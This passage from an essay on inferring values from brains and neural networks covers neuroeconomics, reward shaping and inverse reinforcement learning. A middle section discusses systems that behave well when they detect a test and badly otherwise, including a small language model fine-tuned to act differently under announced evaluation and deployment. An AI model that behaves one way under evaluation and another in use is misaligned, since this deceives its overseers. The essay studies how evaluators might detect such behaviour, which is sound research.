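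Hayden and Niv's second argument is that different ways of measuring a person's values give different answers, which should not happen if she were reading them off a single internal function. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when someone asks for them. A person who does this can still answer consistently, because the process may tend to settle on the same answer. Consistent choices therefore do not show that a stored value produced them.

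### Neurons that respond to the alternative

Neural recordings give another reason to doubt that choices rest on internal value. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found cells that responded strongly to the better of two rewards. These cells responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. A value on a common scale shouldn't depend on what else is available. Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that the cells signal relative preference. If so, the signal already contains the result of a comparison, and what the brain compared is still unknown.

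Defenders reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates, so they adjust their firing to the range of rewards on offer. Suppose a cell can fire at most 20 times a second. When rewards range from 0 to 2 drops, it fires 20 times a second for 2 drops. When they range from 0 to 10, it fires 4 times a second for the same 2 drops. The cell still tracks value, but on a scale that depends on the range of rewards. If so, cells should adapt to that range over a stretch of trials and ignore the particular alternative on any one trial. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that the response of orbitofrontal cells to one juice did not depend on which other juice was offered with it, which supports the defenders. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that finding but count more studies that support the opposing view.

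Stretching also affects behaviour. *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Moneta, Grossman and Schuck, 2024) describes an experiment in which people learned to choose among outcomes worth 14 to 50 points in one set and 14 to 86 in another. When they later chose between options from different sets, they relied on how good each option had been within its own set, and lost points as a result. So even if the cells do represent value, utilities inferred in one setting may not predict choices in another.

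### An actor that keeps no record of value

Hayden and Niv propose instead that brains often learn directly what to do. Their main example is the actor-critic, a standard two-part design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates the value of the current state, averaged over the actions the agent tends to take there, and uses this estimate to compute prediction errors. The actor keeps a weight for each action, which goes up after a positive error and down after a negative one. The agent takes actions with higher weights more often.

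Suppose that four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that starts by choosing at random gets 2.25 drops on average, so that is what the critic comes to expect. The errors are then −1.25 for the first action, −0.25 for the second and +0.75 for each of the last two. As the better actions take over, the critic's estimate climbs to 3, and neither of them produces an error any more. The agent may end up always choosing the third action or always choosing the fourth, depending on which it happened to favour along the way. Hayden and Niv give illustrative weights for an agent that settles on the third:

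| Action | Drops of juice | Actor's weight partway through | Actor's weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The agent earns the most juice possible, but its final weight for the fourth action, one of the two best, is the same as its weight for the worst. Partway through learning, the fourth action's weight is already closer to the second action's than to that of the other best action. The critic stores a value of 3, but that is the value of being in the situation, not of any individual action.

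Utilities fitted to this agent's choices would put the third action far above the fourth, even though both give the same reward. The actor's weights would match those utilities, but the match would confirm only that the agent tends to choose the third action. The agent's prediction errors would also look just like the dopamine responses that Schultz and colleagues recorded, so those responses are no evidence that the animal stores a value for each option. Removing the third action could distinguish the two kinds of agent. An agent that had stored the rewards would switch to the fourth immediately, while the actor would have to learn again.

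Some experiments on people fit an actor better. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues taught people which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When people then had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to choose the losing one. They would do this if they had learned "choose this one" and "avoid that one" rather than what each option was worth. But people who stored each option's value relative to the other in its pair would make the same mistake, so Hayden and Niv go too far in concluding that value learning can't explain the result.

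### Telling value from preference

Hayden and Niv also raise a problem that better recordings would not solve. A researcher might find neurons whose firing follows a monkey's values perfectly and changes as predicted whenever those values change. To learn whether the cells signal value or merely preference, meaning the tendency to choose one thing over another, she needs a case where the two differ. But she infers values from preferences, so her method can never show a difference. If she allows that they can differ, she has to define value without referring to choice, and there is no agreed way to do that. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem" because there is no fixed point outside the system against which to calibrate an inferred value.

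The problem has practical consequences because experimenters can change preferences without changing the reward. Directing a person's attention to a snack can make her choose it more often later. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with such preferences, and Hayden and Niv treat this as evidence against interpreting that activity as economic value. A defender of the value interpretation could answer that attention made the snack worth more to her. The data don't rule this out, but the answer risks circularity, since any change in choice can be redescribed as a change in value. The same difficulty applies to the evaluative direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma, because they defined it by how well it tracked and changed the model's choices.

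The circularity may be less severe than Hayden and Niv suggest, since they themselves propose testing for properties that a scalar value must have and a preference need not, such as whether the values of two rewards add up. The problem also does not show that the brain computes no value. It limits what anyone can learn from correlations with choice, including someone who wants to prove that value is absent.

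### The orbitofrontal cortex as a map

The cells that follow value may have some function other than signalling it. One proposal is that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the state of the task, which is everything the animal needs to know about its situation to predict what happens next. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, illustrates the idea with a pedestrian at a kerb. Crossing now leads to the far pavement with probability 0.6 and to hospital with probability 0.4, while waiting leaves her where she is. The states and the probabilities linking them form a map. If reaching the far side is worth 1 and hospital −10, the value of crossing is 0.6 − 4, or −3.4. On this theory, value is one of several things the brain can derive from the map.

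Some of the evidence comes from tasks with states that cannot be seen. In a study by Nicolas Schuck and colleagues, people looked at a face and a house superimposed and judged whether one of them was old or young, switching to the other whenever the age changed. This required remembering the previous trial, which created 16 distinct states. A classifier could tell the 16 apart from scans of the orbitofrontal cortex. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe a similar experiment in which rats smelled odours in two alternating sequences with identical rewards at each position. Orbitofrontal neurons distinguished the sequences even at positions where the odours were identical too, which value cannot explain because it was the same in both.

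Zhou and colleagues also report that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex with light did not change the choices of rats trained to choose between food pellets of different kinds and amounts. Normally, letting a rat fill up on one kind of pellet beforehand changes its choices in a way that depends on which pellet it prefers. With the region silenced, this relationship disappeared. The rats seemed to need the region to work out a new value from what they knew, but not to act on a value they already had.

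Some evidence also counts against the map theory. Barack describes monkeys that kept track of a hidden strategy as well as healthy monkeys did, despite extensive damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. Other regions, including the hippocampus, also appear to represent task states. Padoa-Schioppa rejects some of the evidence against value cells because it concerns learning, and he thinks the values animals use in economic choice are unrelated to the values of learning theory. Researchers have also proposed compromises in which the orbitofrontal cortex updates the values attached to states that other regions represent.

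Studies of artificial networks suggest that state and value may not need to be represented separately. Moneta and colleagues reviewed studies of deep reinforcement learning, in which a many-layered network learns from reward. In a network that had learned to play Atari games, the last layer grouped screens partly by predicted value and partly by how they looked or what strategy they called for. Single units often respond to mixtures of context, recent events and value. In a network that learned a spatial task, only 10 to 50 per cent of units were selective for value, and units unrelated to value were linked just as strongly to good performance.

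The Atari network computes value by construction, since it outputs a value for each possible move, yet only its final layer is devoted to value. A mixture of state and value inside a system is therefore poor evidence that the system doesn't compute value, although it does suggest that a search for units that signal only value will often fail. It is uncertain whether such networks resemble the orbitofrontal cortex. Moneta and colleagues call the few direct comparisons inconclusive, and one of those comparisons found no link.

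### Policies that need not store their reward

Hayden and Niv's actor has a close relative in AI. Developers often train a policy with a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the network directly towards actions that earned more reward. In its simplest form the update is

θ_new = θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's weights, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, R is the reward and α is the learning rate. The baseline b is the reward that the developers' algorithm expected, often a critic's estimate. The last term is the direction in which to change the weights to make the same action more likely. If an answer scores 3 against a baseline of 2, the update moves the weights one unit in that direction. An answer that scores 1 moves them one unit the other way.

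The reward only scales the size of each weight change. The network never receives it as an input and never has to predict it. Adding 100 to every score would also raise the baseline by 100, so the weights would change in the same way. The policy can learn which actions to take without learning how good they are.

AI safety researcher Alex Turner drew a broader conclusion in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that, contrary to a common assumption, we should not expect a system trained by reinforcement learning to want reward by default, because reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. If developers reward a cleaning robot each time it bins a piece of litter, the reward strengthens computations such as "there is litter, so pick it up". A computation about the reward itself gets stronger only if the robot was already using it when it earned the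 reward. Turner does not claim that a system could never come to care about reward.

Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same year that a capable system might well learn to pursue whatever its training rewards. Across thousands of tasks, the thought "find out what the graders want and do that" would precede high reward more reliably than any habit about litter, so by Turner's own logic, training would strengthen it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which computations a policy has early in training and how well it understands its situation. Turner's argument also doesn't cover some systems, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which learns to predict reward and uses the predictions to plan its moves, and so represents reward internally.

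Researchers who look inside a policy can't safely assume that they will find a representation of value, or that they won't. A policy may have been trained on a reward function even if a probe fails to find that function inside it. When a probe does find something like value, the cause may be the training set-up. Developers sometimes let the policy and the critic share most of their layers, which forces the shared activations to carry value whether or not the policy's choices depend on it.

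### How stable language models' preferences are

If language models construct their preferences when asked, their answers should depend a good deal on how people ask. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. On each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items in pairs, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the more populous American city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task's 1,225 pairs came up repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

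Chawla and colleagues checked a condition that holds whenever choices come from one set of utilities plus the same kind of noise for every item. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models fell short by more than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

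This is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues than it seems, because they gave each outcome its own amount of noise, and the condition need not hold when the noise is unequal. For example, if three items have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 4 for the first and 0.5 for the others, the first beats the second 60 per cent of the time and the second beats the third 92 per cent, but the first beats the third only 69 per cent. Outright cycles like the one with the athlete do rule out a single ordering, even with unequal noise, but Mazeika and colleagues found very few of those in their largest models.

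Chawla and colleagues explain the cycles by supposing that a model holds several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. If a third of its answers follow the ordering A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three and C beats A two times in three. This account often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering. On the car dilemmas, the estimated number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the estimate was also high, at 4.86, when OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of cities, a task with right answers. Gaps in the model's knowledge could produce that result, so several orderings need not mean several sets of values. The method also became less reliable in simulations with as many as five orderings.

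How closely a model's choices match the values it endorses in the abstract also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both the comparisons and the dilemmas, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. Allowing it to answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons raised the correlation to about 0.7, because this removed weak preferences. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

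The last result partly reflects the method, since Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers and some models gave almost only neutral answers. Still, they show that forcing a choice can produce a ranking even when a model is indifferent. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) had earlier found in *Alignment Revisited* that the probability of following a principle in a concrete scenario differed from the probability of endorsing it by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, some of their paired questions are about different things. In one pair, the model is asked whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, then told to be Peter and choose between two women. A model could answer both questions sincerely and still count as inconsistent.

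Changes that preserve the meaning make a cleaner test. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports that translating 18 forced-choice dilemmas into English shifted eight models' probability of choosing a given side by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six of the 18 choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Relabeling the options barely affected most of the 30 models at some time horizons but had more effect at others. Rewriting the scenario around the choice shifted some models by more than 20 percentage points and barely shifted others.

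Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that the preference rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, and also when they changed the capitalisation, punctuation or spacing or added typos. The two findings are compatible because the outcomes they ranked run from a gift of a kayak to an asteroid impact, and a ranking over such a wide range can survive translation even if choices between similarly ranked outcomes change. A probe trained on those utilities could then be accurate for outcomes that are far apart in value but of little use for predicting which side of a hard dilemma the model will take.

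## The view that internals cannot settle what a system values

Neuroscientists who find value signals in the brain and those who doubt them mostly agree that looking inside the brain is a sensible way to check a claim about what a person or animal values. Some economists and philosophers disagree. In their view, the claim that a monkey values grape juice three times as much as apple juice only summarises how it chooses, so a brain recording could neither confirm nor refute it.

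### Economic models as summaries of choice

In the 1953 essay that introduced his billiards player, Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, even if its assumptions are plainly false. Geometry would therefore predict the player's shots just as well if a brain scan found no geometric calculation in his brain.

Hayden and Niv point out that some economists go further and hold that whether economic variables are real is not a question for economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which circulated from 2005 and was published in 2008. They were responding to Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who had argued that economists need to know how the brain makes decisions.

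Part of the case for this view concerns what words mean. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Pesendorfer compares two statements about risk aversion. Camerer and his co-authors wrote that fear drives much risk-averse behaviour and seems largely traceable to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. A finance textbook defines a risk-averse person as someone whose utility for money is concave, meaning that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. For example, if a person's utility is the square root of the money she receives, a coin toss for £100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain £25. Anyone who would swap that coin toss, worth £50 on average, for £25 is risk averse by the textbook's definition, whether she does so out of fear or after calm calculation.

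A discovery about the amygdala therefore can't contradict textbook economics. Econlib (2006) accepts this part of the argument, noting that no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers either, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate by definition.

Their argument about evidence is a dilemma. If someone bases a new theory on brain data, either it predicts choices that the old theory didn't, and then choices can test it, or it predicts the same choices, and then the change is "vacuous". Either way, the brain data drop out. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, sets out the reasoning in equations. Let y be what a person buys, x the things economists usually measure, such as prices and income, and ω everything they don't. Brain activity z depends on x and ω, and purchases depend on all three:

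y = f(x, ω)

z = Z(x, ω) and y = Y(z, x, ω)

so f(x, ω) = Y(Z(x, ω), x, ω)

Economists want to know how purchases respond to conditions such as a sales tax, while neuroscientists want to know which brain processes produce those responses. Two different brain processes can produce the same response, just as 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 both make 8. If they do, someone who wants to predict how the tax will affect spending doesn't need to know which process is at work. If the two processes lead to noticeably different responses to the tax, ordinary data on prices and purchases should show it.

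### Choices that nobody has observed

The dilemma assumes that economists can get the choices they need. Bernheim shares many of Gul and Pesendorfer's concerns, but thinks even the most sceptical economist must admit that the right data are sometimes unavailable and rarely come from ideal conditions. Camerer's *The case for mindful economics* gives the example of a company that has to forecast demand for a new product before anyone can buy it. Past choices are a poor guide if the product has little in common with older ones.

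The billiards example shows why internals might help. Suppose two players make identical shots on every ordinary table, one by working out the angles and the other by habit. Geometry predicts both players' shots equally well until someone installs bouncier cushions, when the player who calculates can probably adjust sooner. Anyone who knew how each player chose his shots could have predicted this difference before the cushions were changed.

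Camerer also describes a case in which brain data predicted choices. Gul and Pesendorfer had complained that their opponents had no example of a choice parameter observed through brain imaging. In a 2005 study, Hsu, Camerer and colleagues estimated from people's choices how much each person disliked bets with unknown odds. People who disliked such bets less had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers extended this relationship to a person with no activity there, which predicted a parameter of 0.85. They then tested patients with damage to the region, whose choices gave 0.82.

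The result is impressive, but Camerer reports the two numbers without margins of error, and a single close match could be luck. Gul and Pesendorfer could also reply that it still took choices to confirm the prediction. That is true, and it supports half of their dilemma. But the scans supplied the prediction before the patients had made any choices, so they were useful until the choices were available.

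Sometimes even a full record of choices leaves a question open. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), gives an example from finance, where a standard equation sets the price of an asset:

p = E[mx]

Here x is the payoff and m reflects how much investors want money in the circumstances in which the payoff arrives. Leaving uncertainty aside, if a price falls from 100 to 90, m could have fallen from 1 to 0.9, or investors could now expect a payoff of 90. Prices alone can't show whether investors' preferences or beliefs changed. Surveys of what investors expect might show this, and they would have practical value if they also predicted later prices.

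These replies show that internal evidence can help in principle, but its record in economics is thinner. As of 2015, Noahpinion could not think of an example of neuroscience contributing much to economics, and judged that Gul and Pesendorfer's warnings about the difficulty had held up. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, reports the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli's argument that a neural notion of utility has made matters less definite. Economists already had one utility that fits choices and another that measures how good an experience feels. A utility measured in neurons adds a third, and someone still has to decide which one counts when they differ.

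### Values as dispositions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a related position on minds. Adopting what he called the intentional stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The easiest way to predict a good chess computer's moves, for instance, is to assume that it wants to win and work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have those beliefs and desires.

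Dennett's claim is stronger than Friedman's. Friedman's "as if" leaves open whether the billiards player knows any geometry, but on Dennett's view there is no further fact about whether the computer wants to win for an engineer to find by opening it up.

Applied to AI, this view holds that a model's values are its dispositions, or what it would do across all the situations it could face. The technical literature sometimes adopts a similar definition without taking a position on the philosophy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines an alignment hypothesis as a specification of how an agent behaves across all possible interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses such as conversations. Under this definition, the behaviour can come from goals, preferences or rules.

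This view makes some puzzles about language models easier. Gemma chose differently when Gilg and colleagues told it to play an evil character, which raised the question of whose preferences their probe had found. A dispositionalist can answer that Gemma's values include the whole pattern of favouring harmless tasks under one prompt and harmful ones under another. This answer doesn't assume a fixed character underneath. But a few hundred choices made under one prompt reveal only a small part of the pattern.

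### A system that recognises tests

The hardest case for this view is a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise. Dispositionalists can deny that such a system has good values even while it passes its tests, because it is disposed to misbehave in situations that have not yet come up. A glass is likewise fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But dispositionalists then have to explain how anyone could detect the system's disposition to misbehave.

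Santos-Grueiro argues that tests of behaviour alone can't settle what a system values. His theorem assumes that the evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of histories. It also assumes that some of the possible systems respond to a signal correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a prompt, and that two of the possible systems behave identically in every history the evaluator sees but differently elsewhere. The evaluator can't tell these two apart, because the chance of any particular test record depends only on the evaluator's inputs and on how likely the system is to give each response, and both are the same for the two systems. A benchmark, a team of people trying to provoke bad behaviour or any other test based on the same histories would do no better than guessing which of the two it was testing.

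The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two systems agree wherever the evaluator looks and differ elsewhere, the conclusion follows immediately, even if neither system can detect a test. Similarly, testing a bridge with lorries of up to 40 tonnes does not show whether it can carry one of 60 tonnes.

A system that can detect tests defeats the usual remedy of testing on a random sample of the situations it will meet in use. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surrounded the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. A robust agent avoided the lava with or without guardrails, while a conditional one took the safe path when it saw plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it didn't. He ran 100,000 episodes for each agent in each setting.

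| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

More tests with guardrails would never have separated the two agents. Ten runs on layouts drawn at random from actual use would have exposed the conditional agent more than 99 per cent of the time. The example is therefore a strong argument for making tests resemble actual use, and a weaker one for examining internals. Examining internals becomes important when evaluators can't make tests similar enough to use, perhaps because the dangerous situations are rare or because a capable system detects small differences.

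Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in use can diverge:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. I is how much information all the system's observations together carry about which setting it is in, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the system has only one clue to which it is in, which is right 60 per cent of the time. That clue carries about 0.02 nats, so V can be at most about 0.2. A system that took one action whenever the clue pointed to a test, and another whenever it didn't, would reach that limit.

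The limit is reassuring about common behaviour but much less so about rare behaviour. A cue that appears in one real conversation in a thousand, and never in a test, carries very little information, but a system could still do something disastrous whenever the cue appears and never do it in a test.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to show that language models can behave conditionally. He trained it to answer every request with the label "refuse" if its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" if they announced deployment. On new requests, it gave the right label every time. But when he reworded the announcements without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. Two thirds of its answers to the reworded versions contained no valid label, and nearly all the labels it did produce were "refuse",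 whichever setting the instructions described.

The model had apparently learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognise tests in general. Santos-Grueiro treats the ease of training it as evidence that learning does not naturally favour simpler, unconditional policies. But he rewarded the conditional behaviour directly, so the experiment shows that a network can learn a conditional policy and provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces one.

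He notes that passing a test doesn't imply that a system is deceptive, and that tests remain useful for finding failures and measuring performance on the kinds of cases they cover. He objects to treating a pass as proof of how the system will behave everywhere.

### What internals can add to the dispositional view

Santos-Grueiro suggests recording the system's activations along with its actions. Two systems that act identically in every test can still be told apart if their activations differ in some tests. In the lava example, the conditional agent has to work out how many guardrails there are before it picks a path, even during the tests. He doesn't claim that current methods for interpreting activations can give guarantees.

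A difference in activations would not be enough, since the robust agent might detect the guardrails too. A researcher would need to know whether the number of guardrails affects the agent's choice. During a test, she could change the activations that represent this number to what they would be if the guardrails were missing, and see whether the agent took the shortcut. If it did, she would have learned something about how it behaves in use without running it outside the test.

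Dispositionalists can accept this evidence and keep their view. They would have to concede that Gul and Pesendorfer's dilemma fails when the decisive choices lie in the future or are too dangerous to wait for. They would also have to let internal evidence override a long record of good behaviour. If the researcher found the shortcut, 100,000 clean test runs should not reassure anyone. But they would describe the shortcut as evidence of what the agent would do, just as a crack in a glass is evidence that it will break.

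People who look for values inside a system must also concede that their readings are credible because they predict behaviour, as when the patients' choices came out close to the number from the scans. If a signal matched a system's fitted utilities perfectly, but changing it would not change the system's behaviour in any situation, it would be hard to explain why that signal should be called the system's values.

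They would still disagree about two systems that behaved identically in every possible situation, where one weighed outcomes and the other followed an enormous list of rules. A dispositionalist would say that the two systems have the same values, and no experiment could prove her wrong. Pesendorfer makes a similar point about economists' notion of welfare, which he calls a definition that critics can replace but not disprove.

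The choice of definition makes no difference to predicting what the two systems will do, but it may matter to someone who wants to know whether either system has interests of its own. Most people would hesitate to say that a vending machine's selections make it better off, for example, even if a person in its place would have selected the same things. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that even standard economics relies on evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any choice procedure.

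## Whether internal evidence can separate rewards that behaviour cannot

A reward function inferred from behaviour always has rivals that fit the behaviour just as well. Even if internal recordings can't settle what a system values, it might be useful to know which ones would rule out some of these rivals. For one large family of rivals, a few lines of algebra show that recording the prediction error would not help, because it is the same for every member. This is awkward for neuroscience, since the field's best-known match between model and brain signal is based on the prediction error.

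### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell pointed out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced the method. They worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, because all policies are equally good when every reward is zero.

Some rivals differ only in their units. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what is worth doing. Others disagree about what the agent likes. A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell had shown in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one can add a certain kind of bonus to any reward function without changing the optimal policy:

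r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s' is the state it enters, and Φ, the potential, is any function of state. The agent gains the potential of each state when it enters and loses the same amount when it leaves, so no route becomes better or worse relative to the others. Ng and colleagues were interested in training. Developers often speed up learning by rewarding progress towards a goal, a practice called reward shaping, and they don't want the extra rewards to teach the agent something else. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from a change of units, any other addition can change the optimal policy in some environment.

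Joar Skalse and colleagues extended the result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) to every change of reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They note that people mostly use an inferred reward function to compute an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose as long as the task stays the same.

Distinguishing between rewards that fit the same behaviour matters when someone wants to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Economists inferred Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under lower ones. Two reward functions could fit the old purchases equally well and still give different forecasts.

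### Which recordings would help

Suppose a monkey sits in front of a dark lamp (state A). The lamp comes on (state B), then goes off as a drop of juice arrives, which ends the trial. The discount factor γ is 1. The obvious reward function gives the monkey 0 when the lamp comes on and 1 when the juice arrives.

If the potential is 0.5 for state B and 0 everywhere else, the shaped reward function gives the monkey 0.5 when the lamp comes on, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the lamp goes off and the juice arrives. A monkey with this reward function likes juice exactly as much as a monkey with the original one, but it also likes the lamp coming on and dislikes it going off by the same amount.

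| After training | Wants only juice | Also likes the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when the lamp comes on | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward when the lamp goes off and juice arrives | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of A (lamp dark) | 1 | 1 |
| Value of B (lamp lit) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Prediction error when the lamp comes on | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error when juice arrives | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error if no juice arrives | −1 | −1 |

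In the last row, the experimenter withholds the juice but the lamp still goes off. The monkey that likes the lamp expected 0.5 and gets −0.5, while the monkey that wants only juice expected 1 and gets 0, so both get 1 less than they expected.

The same thing happens with any potential. Added up from state s₀ onwards, the extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

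Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. If the potential is 0 at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, so the new value of any state is V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Putting the new reward and the new values into the formula for the prediction error gives

δ' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s) = δ

If dopamine cells signal the prediction error, recordings from them can't show which of the two monkeys an experimenter has once the monkey has learned what to expect. This is an inference from the algebra, not an experimental finding, and it depends on the linking hypothesis. If dopamine tracked reward itself, the cells would respond to the lamp in only one of the monkeys, and the recordings would distinguish them.

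For the mice whose dopamine correlated with inferred rewards, comparing their dopamine with prediction errors instead would be fairer, but it could not distinguish the inferred reward function from shaped versions of it.

A cell that tracked the value of the current state would separate the two rewards better. It would fire equally in A and B if the monkey wants only juice, and less in B if the monkey also likes the lamp. Cells that track the difference in value between two available actions would not help, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

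Even the value cell needs a careful linking hypothesis. Suppose the cell tracks expected juice but light slightly suppresses its firing. It will then fire less in B, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the monkey likes the lamp.

Linear probes on a network have the same weakness, but worse. If weights w read V from the activations and weights u read Φ, then w − u reads V − Φ. A network that represents the expected juice almost certainly also represents whether the lamp is on, so a researcher could train a successful probe for either monkey's values. To tell the two apart, she would need to know which combination the network uses.

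### Where the ambiguity ends

The prediction errors match only if the monkeys follow the same policy and have finished learning. On the first trial, when every value estimate is 0, the monkey that wants only juice has errors of 0 at the lamp and 1 at the juice, while the monkey that likes the lamp has an error of 0.5 at both. Recordings from untrained animals therefore look more promising for telling the two rewards apart.

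Early recordings can separate such rewards only if the experimenter knows what the animal expected at the start. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that doesn't receive them but starts with the potential built into its value estimates. In the example, suppose a monkey wants only juice but starts out expecting a lit lamp to be worth 0.5, perhaps because lamps have meant food before. Its errors on the first trial are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the other monkey's. At a learning rate of 0.5, both monkeys then have errors of 0.5 and 0.25 on the second trial.

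Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing more behaviour can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. They studied agents that trade some reward for randomness in their choices, and found that it can be enough to observe the same reward function under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. In the example, suppose each monkey discounts future rewards by half at every step. The monkey that likes the lamp gains 0.5 when it comes on and loses only 0.25 in present terms when it goes off, so it would switch on the lamp for its own sake. Experimenters can't easily change how steeply a monkey discounts, but developers choose the discount factor when they train a network.

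Changing the environment can help identify a reward when the reward comes from taking an action. To test whether the monkey enjoyed pressing the button that lights the lamp, the experimenter could disconnect the button and see whether the monkey kept pressing. All such tests assume that the system pursues the same things in the new setting, which may be false of a model that can tell when it is being tested.

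### Bad planning or different wishes

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent is competent at getting what it wants. Without that assumption, its behaviour leaves its reward almost entirely ambiguous. A man who loses to his daughter at chess every evening might want to win but play badly, or he might want her to win and lose on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R plus a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. Someone who observes the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. They point out that every reward function belongs to such a pair, because some planner ignores the reward and outputs π.

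A monkey that always chooses grape juice over apple might want grape juice and plan well. It might instead want nothing and reach for grape by reflex, or hate grape juice and plan so perversely that it always picks what it likes least. The same three explanations would fit its behaviour in every other situation, so watching it in more environments would not help to separate them, although it did help with shaping.

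Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The reflex explanation adds almost nothing to the policy, so it is close to the shortest possible. The explanation most people would find reasonable is longer because it also has to separate the agent's mistakes from its wishes. Every reasonable pair also has a mirror image that reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner reverse it back, which takes about one extra instruction.

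The argument is partly informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. They argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

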